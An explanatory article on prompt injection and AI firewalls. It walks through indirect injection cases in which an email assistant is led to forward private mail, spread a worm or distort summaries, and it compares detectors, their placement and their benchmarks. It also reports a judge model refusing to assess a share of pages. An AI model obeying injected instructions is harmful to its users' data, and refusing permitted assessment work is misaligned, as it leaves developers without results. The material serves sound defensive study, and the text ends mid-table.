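# AI firewalls and secure-by-design development for AI systems

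## Prompt injection, and what firewalls and secure design are meant to do about it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, file stores and web browsers, so much of what a model reads comes from people its user has never met. Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's.

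Developers have two broad defenses against prompt injection. An AI firewall is a filter outside the model that inspects its inputs and outputs and allows, edits, flags or blocks them. In secure-by-design development, the maker takes responsibility for security and builds it into the product's requirements and architecture from the start, so that the product stays safe even when an attacker has deceived the model.

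### How an application builds a prompt

Some AI assistants can already read a user's email, search their files and send messages. In *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Egbon (2026) described giving Anthropic's Claude access to an inbox as helpful, but warned that letting it send email without the user's approval could create problems.

When the user asks this assistant for a summary of the day's mail, the application sends the model a system prompt, followed by the user's request and the emails themselves. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and how it should behave. Software frameworks often combine these pieces using templates, in which the developer's fixed wording has gaps for whatever the user typed or a search returned. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the result as one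 flat stream of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Only more text in that stream separates the developer's words from a stranger's.

The assistant is also an agent, meaning a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over several steps. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment for agents, with simulated email, calendars, files and bank accounts. It follows the usual arrangement, in which the prompt includes a description of every available tool. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run a function, such as sending an email, with arguments the model has chosen. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then writes either another call or a final answer. If the user wants a plumber's quote forwarded to a flatmate, the assistant might search the inbox, open two or three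 messages and then forward the quote. By the time it sends anything, the prompt contains several passages that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in content the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes the two by what the attacker must control. A direct attacker only needs to be able to query the model, while an indirect attacker must control some resource that the model will later read. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user.

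*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. Indirect injection is the kind that matters most for the email assistant, because anyone who knows the user's address can add text to the model's input by sending an email.

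Prompt injection can even happen by accident. *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of one of his programs. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. The search had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt for a gerbil character, and the model had followed that prompt.

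A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its own rules, for instance to get content that its maker trained it to refuse. Willison proposes that an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt has committed both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term more narrowly, only for attacks in which a third party misleads the model, which excludes direct injection.

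The distinction matters to anyone buying a filter. A detector (the part of a firewall that judges whether a text is malicious) may have been trained on jailbreaks, which tend to ask for forbidden material. A malicious email to the assistant can ask for something ordinary, like forwarding a document, and Willison warns that such a detector may miss it.

### Why the flaw persists

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The site sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value and never as a command, whatever it contains.

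In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that a similar fix probably won't work for prompt injection. A database engine executes instructions and stores data, so engineers could enforce the difference between them. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It predicts the next token from the text so far, and it does this in the same way whether the text came from the developer or a stranger. Training a model to favour instructions, or labelling some of the text as data, adds the distinction on top of a mechanism that lacks it.

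David C therefore prefers another comparison. A "confused deputy" is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. The email assistant fits this description because it has the user's permissions and may act on the words of a sender who has none. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because no known fix removes the confusion. Developers can still make attacks less likely and less damaging, chiefly through safeguards outside the model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves.

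The argument is based on how current models work, and its conclusion is only that it is "very possible" that no total mitigation will come. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in a full solution, wrote in the same month that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Some research tries to build the missing distinction into the model. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* (2025) rotates that representation by 90 degrees whenever the token belongs to data, so the same word has a different representation depending on its role. Across several families of open models, this separated instructions from data much better than the standard design, and it lowered the success of both direct and indirect injections without any safety training. The missing distinction is therefore a result of how people have built these models so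 far, and future models could include it. But the experiments covered only single exchanges, where instructions and data are easier to tell apart than in an agent's loop. ASIDE also lacks the guarantee of a parameterised query, which makes one outcome impossible. It gives the model a clearer signal, but the model may still fail to act on it.

### What one email could do

Suppose an attacker knows only the user's address. David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker were given the tools directly. With this assistant, the attacker could read all the mail, search all the files and send messages in the user's name.

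The most obvious gain for an attacker is stolen email, and NIST describes an email program's model forwarding selected messages to an inbox that the attacker controls. The attacker might also have the assistant write to the user's colleagues or bank from the real account, which is more convincing than a forged address. NIST, like Greshake and colleagues, raises the possibility of a worm, in which the assistant sends the malicious text to everyone in the contact list and their assistants do the same. Some attacks work without sending anything, by making the assistant's summary leave out an urgent warning or misstate what a supplier wrote. The user may act on that summary, since a fluent summary gives little reason to open the original.

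Such emails are in circulation. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email sought an employee's name and address, and it worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail.

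How fully the user specifies a task affects the danger. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks on agents, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks with no defence in place. The attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user had left the choice of action open, and in 13.9% when the user had specified the task fully. On this evidence, asking the email assistant to "deal with" the inbox is probably riskier than asking it to forward one named file.

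### Four places to defend

The deepest of these defenses is the model's training. A developer can show the model many examples of data containing commands and reward it for continuing with the user's task. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes one method, StruQ, which puts a special separator in front of data and trains the model to respect it. Other methods train the model to prioritize the system prompt over the user, and the user over anything a tool returns. OpenAI says its training defeats most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations, though this is the company's account of its own product. A firm that rents another company's model usually can't change how it was trained.

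The application can also mark untrusted text in the prompt by wrapping each email in delimiters or tags and telling the model to treat whatever lies between them as material to read, not as instructions. This technique, often called spotlighting, adds almost no overhead. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends such labels as good engineering but denies that they create a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its label, which is a reason for caution about relying on labels.

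Strictly speaking, an AI firewall is a filter outside the model. It could examine each email before the assistant reads it, and each outgoing message before it is sent. Because the filter is separate software, a firm can add it to a model someone else controls and update it without retraining the model. NIST notes that if the filter is itself a language model, attackers can target it too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

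The design of the whole system also determines what a deceived model can do. The assistant might be allowed only to draft messages, leaving the user to send them, or it might be allowed to send messages only to people already in the address book. A rule like the second is a deterministic control, which means that ordinary code enforces it and the result does not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI compares this to customer service, where a company expects some customers to lie to its staff, so it trains the staff and also uses the payment system to limit how much they can refund.

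Training, marking and filtering all make an injection less likely to work, while secure design mostly limits the damage when one does. A product can use all four together.

### Where the firewall analogy comes from, and where it fails

The term "AI firewall" comes from web security, where a web application firewall (WAF) checks each incoming request to a website for signs of known attacks. In March 2024 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced a Firewall for AI, which it said would work "like a traditional WAF" and scan every prompt for patterns and signatures of attack. Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Unveils a Firewall Designed to Keep LLMs Safe* (2024) called it a "bulked up" version of the older product. Cloudflare's firewall kept functions such as rate limiting and sensitive data detection, and added a layer to analyse what the user had written.

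Much of this carries over well. A checkpoint that all traffic must pass is a sensible place to count requests, keep records and look for credit card numbers. The analogy fails when it comes to identifying malicious content. A conventional web application is deterministic, and its requests follow a format that a machine can parse, so a rule can reject anything but digits in a phone number field. But a legitimate email can contain any sentence, including instructions, because people write to each other to ask for things. David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases because malicious requests have no fixed wording, and an attacker can keep rewording them.

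A firewall may also lack the context to tell whether a message is legitimate. An impostor's message asking the user to send invoices to a new address may use the same words as a routine request from the accountant. OpenAI argues that "AI firewalling" of this kind does not usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. OpenAI gives no figures for this claim, so it needs to be tested against measurements.

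### How to measure a defence

Researchers use several measures, and a vendor can make almost any product look good by quoting only one. The examples below all come from one hypothetical test of the email assistant with a filter in front of it.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted | 12 of 200 malicious emails get a file forwarded: 6% |
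| Benign utility | Share of ordinary tasks completed when no attack is present | The assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks: 90% |
| Utility under attack | Share of the user's tasks completed when an attack is present | It completes 150 of 200 tasks with a malicious email in the inbox: 75% |
| Recall | Share of malicious texts that a detector catches | The filter flags 180 of the 200 malicious emails: 90% |
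| False positive rate | Share of harmless texts that a detector wrongly flags | The filter flags 50 of 5,000 harmless emails: 1% |

Recall measures the detector's performance, while attack success rate measures the whole system's. In the example, the filter misses 20 malicious emails, but only 12 attacks succeed because the model does not follow the instructions in the other 8. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses that the presence of an injection and the success of an attack are separate events, and that a detector trained to find injections may reveal little about whether attacks succeed.

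Debenedetti and colleagues supplied widely used versions of the three system-level measures. Their benchmark pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and conventional code then checks what changed in the simulated mailbox or bank account. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Their measure of utility under attack is slightly stricter than the one in the table, because a task counts only if the attack caused no harmful side effects.

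An AI system can have a low attack success rate because its model is less capable or because a filter interferes with its ordinary work. In their 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's. When *AutoDojo* put a filter called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, the success rate of a fixed, previously known attack fell from below 10% to zero. Benign utility also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%, which means the assistant no longer completed about two-fifths of the work it had completed without the filter.

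False positives need similar care because harmless email far outnumbers malicious email. If one message in a thousand is an attack, a filter with a 1% false positive rate raises about ten false alarms for every real attack.

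## Where an AI firewall sits and what it checks

Suppose the user wants the email assistant to forward the plumber's quote, which arrived as a PDF attachment, to the flatmate. A firewall could inspect the text at every step. Which steps it inspects depends on the product and where the developer installed it.

### The path of one request

The firewall checks the user's message first. A detector can search it for a jailbreak or a direct injection, while other filters look for personal data and topics that the developer has ruled out. At this point the filters have little to check beyond what the user typed, and a request to forward a quote is harmless. A filter that finds a problem can reject the message and end all processing, or alter the message, for example by masking a card number. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, describes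 both options.

The application may also have to mark which words are the user's. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a developer's system prompt can look like an attack because both contain instructions about what role the model should play. Developers who use the basic model calls in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, must put tags around the user's text. If they leave the tags out, the prompt-attack filter doesn't check any of the prompt.

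Many assistants then search the user's files and add relevant passages to the prompt before the model processes it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These passages may contain an indirect injection. Microsoft calls such injections "document attacks", and its Prompt Shields has a separate check for them. The check looks for commands to falsify information, steal or delete data, defraud the user or spread malware. A filter at this point has the passage but may have no record of who wrote it. It can discard a suspicious passage and let the others through, as the "retrieval rails" in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* do.

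Developers can exempt retrieved text from checking. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes using tags to check some parts of a prompt and skip the rest. Exempting the text may be reasonable for a company's own manuals, but it would be a mistake for an inbox, where strangers write the text.

Some checks have to happen even earlier. Search systems often store documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, which ordinary security tools can't inspect. *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, therefore recommends removing sensitive material before converting documents to embeddings.

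The model proposes a call to the search tool to find the quote, and later a call to the send tool. A filter at this checkpoint receives the tool's name and arguments, which for an email include the recipients, subject and body. TrueFoundry, which makes a gateway for agents, points out that this check happens before the tool runs, so the tool never runs if the check fails.

Archestra's *AI Tool Guardrails* gives an example that closely fits the email assistant. The send tool runs if every recipient has an address at the user's company. Otherwise, the system either asks the user for approval or blocks the call. The flatmate is an outsider, so the user would see a request for approval before the quote went out. If nobody is present to approve an agent's call, Archestra's software blocks it. This control is deterministic and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an email was malicious, but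 it would not stop an attacker from having the assistant write to a colleague. Some systems can also rewrite a call's arguments instead of refusing it.

For this assistant, the tool call is also the most important place to check for data loss. If an attacker gets the model to forward private mail, the private text leaves in the arguments of the send tool. The final answer may contain only a harmless statement that the assistant has forwarded the quote, so a filter that checked only the answer would miss the leak.

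Most indirect injections would reach the email assistant in a tool's result, because the search tool returns messages that other people wrote. Microsoft's guardrails can scan everything a tool sends back. Microsoft says that if they detect an indirect attack, the agent stops immediately and does not save the text. Stopping is safe, but it might let anyone who can email the user halt the assistant by sending a message that sets off the filter.

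Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a less disruptive response. In its example, a travel-planning agent opens a review page containing hidden instructions. If a scanner called PromptGuard detects the attack, the agent drops the page. If PromptGuard misses it, another scanner, AlignmentCheck, monitors the agent's reasoning and halts the agent when its goal shifts from planning a trip to collecting the user's data.

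The last check is on the answer, before the user reads it. Filters at this stage look for personal data, secrets such as passwords and access keys, dangerous links, offensive language and insecure code. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists six kinds of data that the filter's basic mode can find, including credit card numbers, US social security numbers and Google Cloud credentials. An advanced mode can also redact what it finds. If the answer contains a link to a known phishing site, Model Armor blocks the entire answer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's filter can mask sensitive details or replace the answer with a prepared message.

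The form of a response can also be a sign that someone has manipulated the model, so FINOS suggests checking for responses that are far too long, in the wrong format or in an unexpected language. When an assistant writes software, Meta's CodeShield analyses the code and rejects insecure changes, which the assistant can then revise and resubmit.

Output filters are less useful for the email assistant than for a public chatbot. The assistant's answers should often contain personal data, because the data belongs to the user or to people the user deals with. A filter that masked every phone number would also mask the plumber's number. And if an injection makes the assistant omit an urgent warning from a summary, the summary contains nothing for the filter to detect.

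### Four places to install it

A company can put a firewall at the edge of its network, in front of the model, in a separate cloud service or inside the agent's own software. Each position gives the firewall access to different text.

At the edge, the firewall runs on a reverse proxy, a server that receives visitors' requests before they reach the application. Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps, formerly Firewall for AI, works this way. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* describes how the system handles a request. The request goes to the nearest Cloudflare data centre. Cloudflare has already identified which of the customer's web addresses lead to language models, partly because most of these take more than a second to respond. Several detectors examine the prompt in parallel, and one gives it a score, with anything below 20 indicating a prompt injection. The customer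 writes rules that block or limit requests based on the results.

This arrangement requires no change to the application, and the same rules can protect every model a company uses. But an edge proxy misses most of what the email assistant does. The plumber's message went to a mail server, and the application fetched it from there, so the message was never part of the user's request. If the application calls its tools from its own servers, those calls don't pass through the proxy either. The proxy then receives only a request to forward a quote and a reply saying the job is done. An edge firewall therefore suits a public chatbot with hostile visitors, but offers little protection against indirect injection.

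A gateway in front of the model handles every call the application makes to it. Those calls include the system prompt and the text of any emails, so the gateway can catch an injection just before the model reads it. The gateway can also inspect a tool call in the model's reply before the application acts on it. However, default settings may omit some of these checks. *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, which connects Kong's gateway to Amazon's filters, checks only input unless the developer changes the setting. A gateway that carries only model traffic also cannot inspect what happens when a tool runs. TrueFoundry's product carries tool traffic as well, and runs checks before and after each tool runs.

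An application can instead send text to a cloud service and wait for a verdict. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a service that lets developers check any text without calling a model. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a similar server that accepts retrieved passages and tool data. Such a service could cover every checkpoint, but only if the developer's code calls it at each one. It also has only the context that the application supplies. Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history, so it can't compare a proposed email with what the user asked for several messages earlier.

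A library runs inside the agent's software and has the widest access. LlamaFirewall is a Python package, and several of its scanners use small models stored on the developer's machine, according to Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*. The library can examine the user's original goal, the model's reasoning between steps, and every tool call and result. AlignmentCheck depends on this access and could not work on an edge proxy. But each team has to install the library in its own agent and keep it up to date, whereas a security department can manage a proxy or gateway centrally.

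Some products come in several of these forms. Akamai's *Protect your AI apps* describes one set-up for applications on the company's edge network and another, through an API, for applications anywhere else. The form can change what a product checks. When an application calls Model Armor directly, the filter can read PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets. Google also builds Model Armor into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that this integration does not support documents. A developer who relied on the integration would have no check on the plumber's PDF.

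### What the main products check

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 17 products. The table covers seven well-known ones and is based on their makers' documentation. It shows what each product can inspect, but not how well it detects attacks.

| Product | User's prompt | Retrieved documents | Tool call | Tool result | Final output |
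|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare: AI Security for Apps | Injection, personal data, unsafe topics | Only if included in the incoming request | Not covered | Not covered | Can log sensitive data |
| Akamai: Firewall for AI | Injection, sensitive data, harmful language | If the application sends them | If it passes through Akamai's gateway | If it passes through Akamai's gateway | Data leaks, toxic language |
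| Microsoft: Prompt Shields and related guardrails | User attacks, harmful content | Document attacks | Harmful content (preview) | Document attacks (preview) | Harmful content, copyrighted text |
| AWS: Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt attacks, banned topics, sensitive data | If the developer marks them for checking | If the application sends it | If the application sends it | Banned topics, sensitive data |
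| Google Cloud: Model Armor | Injection, sensitive data, harmful content, bad links | If the application sends them | On supported Google tool servers | On supported Google tool servers | Same checks as for the prompt |
| NVIDIA: NeMo Guardrails | Jailbreaks, topics, personal data | Passage filtering, personal data | Validation of arguments | Validation of results | Unsafe content, factual errors, sensitive data |
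| Meta: LlamaFirewall | Injection, jailbreaks | Injection, jailbreaks | Departure from the user's goal | Injection, jailbreaks | Insecure code |

Some checks in the table may apply only under certain conditions. Microsoft's tool checks cover agents built in its Foundry Agent Service and work only with tools that support them, such as Azure AI Search and SharePoint. A developer can switch the checks on for an agent that uses other tools, but they will have no effect on those tools. An agent's guardrail also replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a strict violence filter, and the agent has a different setting for user input and output and none for tools. The agent's settings apply, so nothing scans its tool calls.

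Model Armor can check traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to Google Cloud, it screens tool calls, their results and error messages, because a malicious tool could return an injection in an error message. It does not screen the list of available tools or any streamed MCP traffic. The list matters because its tool descriptions go into the model's prompt. Agent Security Index reports that a rival product, Check Point AI Guardrails, does screen tool descriptions.

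Amazon's prompt-attack detection runs only on input, according to documentation from Redpanda, whose agent platform uses the filter. To check an email for injection, a developer must therefore submit it as input, even though it came from a tool.

Cloudflare's detectors also focus on incoming requests. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (2025), Radwan and Deschamps described checks on the model's responses as a major part of the product's future plans. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, updated in August 2026, still describes scanning only incoming requests, and only those in JSON, a common format for structured data. A separate Cloudflare feature can log sensitive data in responses.

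NeMo Guardrails has a type of filter for every checkpoint. Developers choose which to use, and NVIDIA says input and output filters are the most common. Its guide lists jailbreak protection only for user input, so a developer who wants to check retrieved emails for prompt injection would probably have to add a custom filter.

Buyers also need to check whether what they have read about a product is still current. FINOS lists LLM Guard among its suggested open-source tools, but Agent Security Index reports that the tool's maintainers stopped developing it in July 2026.

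### What happens after detection

Detecting an attack and stopping it are separate functions, and sometimes separate programs carry them out. Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor* explains that when an application calls Model Armor directly, the service returns its findings and the application's own code decides what to do. If a developer forgets to write that code, the attack goes through even though Model Armor detected it.

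Depending on the verdict, Akamai's API gateway passes clean text, redacts private data, lets a doubtful request proceed while alerting staff, or rejects the request. Most of the other products also have a mode that only records what it finds. Google recommends starting in this mode to learn how often the filter would block legitimate work, then switching to blocking. The command that connects Model Armor to Gemini models across a project selects the recording mode by default. If a company never changes this setting, the filter doesn't block attacks, and it records them only if logging is on.

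### When the filter itself fails

A filter can crash, lose its connection or take too long. A system fails open if it then lets text through unchecked, and fails closed if it refuses the text. Google's Gemini platform fails open when Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or is unavailable in the region. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and responses.

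Zuplo, which makes gateway software that can call Akamai's firewall, chose the opposite default. If the call to Akamai fails, the gateway returns an error and withholds the content, though the customer can change this. In 2025, Radwan and Deschamps described an intermediate policy at Cloudflare, which limited each analysis to two seconds. When time ran out, the system used whichever detections had finished, so a request could proceed with a check for personal data but without a slower check for unsafe topics.

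Failing closed protects the mailbox, but a fault at the filter's supplier can then stop the user's work. The email assistant's policy can vary by action. While the filter is down, the application could let the assistant draft messages but block sending until the filter is working again.

### Logging private text

Security staff need records to investigate attacks and correct false positives. FINOS calls detailed logs of queries, responses and filter actions essential, partly because some attacks can be seen only in statistics over many requests. But for an email assistant, a full log is a second copy of the user's correspondence, and a log of data-loss alerts collects the messages most likely to contain card numbers and passwords.

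Model Armor discards the text after each check unless the customer turns on logging, in which case the log may include extracts. In 2025 Radwan and Deschamps wrote that Cloudflare's system logged only the results of its analysis and did not store the prompt, but Cloudflare now sells a set of rules that records the full body of each request alongside the results. Its architecture document describes encrypting logged prompts so that only people with the customer's private key can read them. The company still has to decide how long to keep the logged prompts.

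### Checking an answer as it appears

Chat products usually stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. A filter can judge a whole answer more reliably than a fragment, but waiting for the whole answer removes the benefit of streaming. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the company's guardrails library waits by default, so the user sees nothing until every check has finished.

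Amazon offers two ways to check a streamed response. In the default synchronous mode, the filter scans each portion before releasing it to the user. In asynchronous mode, the user receives text immediately while the filter scans it in the background and blocks the remaining text if it finds a problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that asynchronous mode may show users inappropriate content before the scan finishes and cannot mask sensitive information.

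Small portions allow the filter to stop a bad answer sooner but require more calls to it, and a phone number or password could be split between two portions. For agents on Bedrock, the guardrail runs every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). Kong lets developers set how much text to collect before each check. FINOS describes another option, in which the application cancels the answer and removes it from the screen when a check fails, though the user may already have read it.

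An application can avoid this trade-off for tool calls. For example, it cannot send an email until the model has finished writing the call, so the filter can check the complete message and all its recipients before the application sends it.

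## How a filter decides what to block

Most detectors are one of three kinds. Pattern rules look for known wording, trained classifiers give each text a score, and judges are general-purpose language models prompted to assess the text. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) also lists detectors that read a model's internal activity, but a company that rents its model usually can't use those.

### Pattern rules

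A pattern rule describes a set of strings, such as any run of sixteen digits. Developers write rules for phrases that often appear in attacks, and the filter blocks any text that matches one. Rules can run in under a millisecond and always produce the same result for the same text. Staff can see which rule a blocked email matched.

But attackers can phrase the same request in many ways. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) tested 75 hand-written patterns covering ten kinds of attack. Their precision, the share of flagged texts that were malicious, was 0.992, but their recall, the share of malicious texts they flagged, was only 0.141. If these figures are right, the patterns almost never flagged harmless text but missed about six attacks in seven. Corll gives both figures for a test set of 524 cases, 248 of them malicious, but they can't both come from that set. A recall of 0.141 would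 mean 35 attacks caught, and precision would then be 1 with no false alarms and at most 0.972 with any. The figures may describe a larger set.

Rules did better on retrieved documents in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026), where they caught 68.8% of attacks but also flagged 12.9% of harmless documents. A language model wrote the test attacks using a limited range of techniques, which probably made them easier to match.

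### Trained classifiers and their thresholds

Developers build a classifier by training a model on thousands of texts labelled malicious or harmless. The model gives each new text a score, and the filter blocks any text whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

Corll's own classifier is a simple example. It finds every run of three to five characters in the text, looks up the weight of each run that has one, and adds the weights to a constant. Runs more typical of attacks raise the total, and runs more typical of harmless text lower it. The classifier flags the text if the total is at least zero. Corll trained it on 5,000 examples, matching attacks with harmless texts of similar language, topic, format and length so that it would not rely on those features.

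Most current classifiers are small language models retrained to output a probability. The security company ProtectAI and Meta each make a widely used one. Meta has released two generations, Prompt-Guard-86M and the later Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The two generations behave very differently, so it matters which one a study tested.

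The table shows Corll's and Rai's results. Corll timed single requests, while Rai processed 32 documents at once and reported the average time per document.

| Test | Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corll: 524 prompts | 75 pattern rules | 0.141 | Not given | Under 1 ms |
| | Corll's linear classifier | 0.960 | 0.112 | Under 1 ms |
| | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.444 | 0.051 | 49 ms |
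| Rai: 659 retrieved documents | Pattern rules | 0.688 | 0.129 | Under 1 ms |
| | ProtectAI's classifier | 0.888 | 0.070 | 13 ms |
| | Prompt-Guard-86M | 0.900 | 0.690 | 6 ms |
| | Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.437 | 0.459 | 88 ms |
| | Rai's classifier | 0.994 | 0.026 | 37 ms |

Corll's classifier caught more than twice as many attacks as Prompt Guard 2, but it also flagged twice as many harmless texts, so some of its lead may come from a lower threshold for flagging text. Llama Guard's poor result is less surprising, because Meta trained it to recognise unsafe content in general, not prompt injection.

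Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their own company's detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public test sets. At one threshold it caught 98.9% of attacks and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts, and at a higher one it caught 95.4% and flagged 1.0%. With 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless texts, the higher threshold would miss 35 more attacks and raise 320 fewer false alarms.

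Developers often start from the false positive rate they can tolerate. To get a rate of 1%, they score a large sample of harmless text and set the threshold so that only 1% of it scores higher. The sample has to resemble the text the filter will check in use.

The trade-off between catching injections and flagging harmless text is much worse for some detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested the PIGuard classifier on the output of AgentDojo's simulated tools. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injections but flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections.

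The AUROC, a common summary measure, hides this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. PIGuard's AUROC was 0.83, which is fairly good. But some harmless outputs scored as high as almost any attack, so a threshold high enough to let them through also let through nearly all the attacks.

Sometimes no threshold is good enough. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three types of detector and tried every threshold. None achieved both an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of at most 10% on harmless prompts about security and similar topics. One detector that scored above 0.98 on an ordinary test still flagged about a third of these harmless prompts. Shire and Kim suggest that the detectors had learned misleading features of the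 text, which changing the threshold can't correct.

### Language models as judges

A judge can be any capable language model with a suitable prompt. In one of Liu's tests, the model is given the user's request and a tool's output, and answers yes or no to whether the output pushes the assistant to do anything beyond that request. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" serves as a score, so a developer can set a threshold for a judge too. Changing what a judge looks for requires only a new prompt, whereas a classifier needs new training examples.

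Judges are often more accurate than small classifiers, but far slower. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 examples. GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.897, against 0.757 for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% of attacks and flagged 13.0% of harmless texts, while Prompt Guard 2 missed 93.2% and flagged 10.0%. The median check took 3.5 seconds with GPT-5.5 and 38 milliseconds with Prompt Guard 2.

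More recent models still raise many false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on web pages, most containing injections found on real websites, and on a clean copy of each page. On HTML pages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections but flagged 14.3% of the clean copies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.0% of the clean copies but caught about 80% of injections.

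A judge may also refuse to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess 25% to 30% of the pages, so a developer using it would need to decide how to count refusals. Counting them as detections raised its false positive rate on HTML from 6.5% to 23.6%.

Judges may be too expensive for busy systems. The leading models cost between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages, while Chen and colleagues' own classifier cost about $0.18. The classifier caught about 98% of injections in HTML, with a false positive rate of 1.35%. But they had trained it on pages from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage over the judges.

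NIST warned that a filter based on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same malicious pages twice, once to classify and once during a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had recognised the injection as an attack when classifying. A separate check can therefore be useful even if it uses the same model as the assistant.

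### Why published scores disagree

A detector can look excellent in one test and useless in another. Liu ran 15 detectors on three sets of injections, setting each detector's threshold separately for each set to give a 1% false positive rate. AgentDojo's injections are in tool outputs. For τ-bench, which simulates customer service, Liu put the injections in product names. BIPIA's are in emails, tables and programming answers. The table shows five of the detectors.

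| Detector | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI's classifier, version 2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
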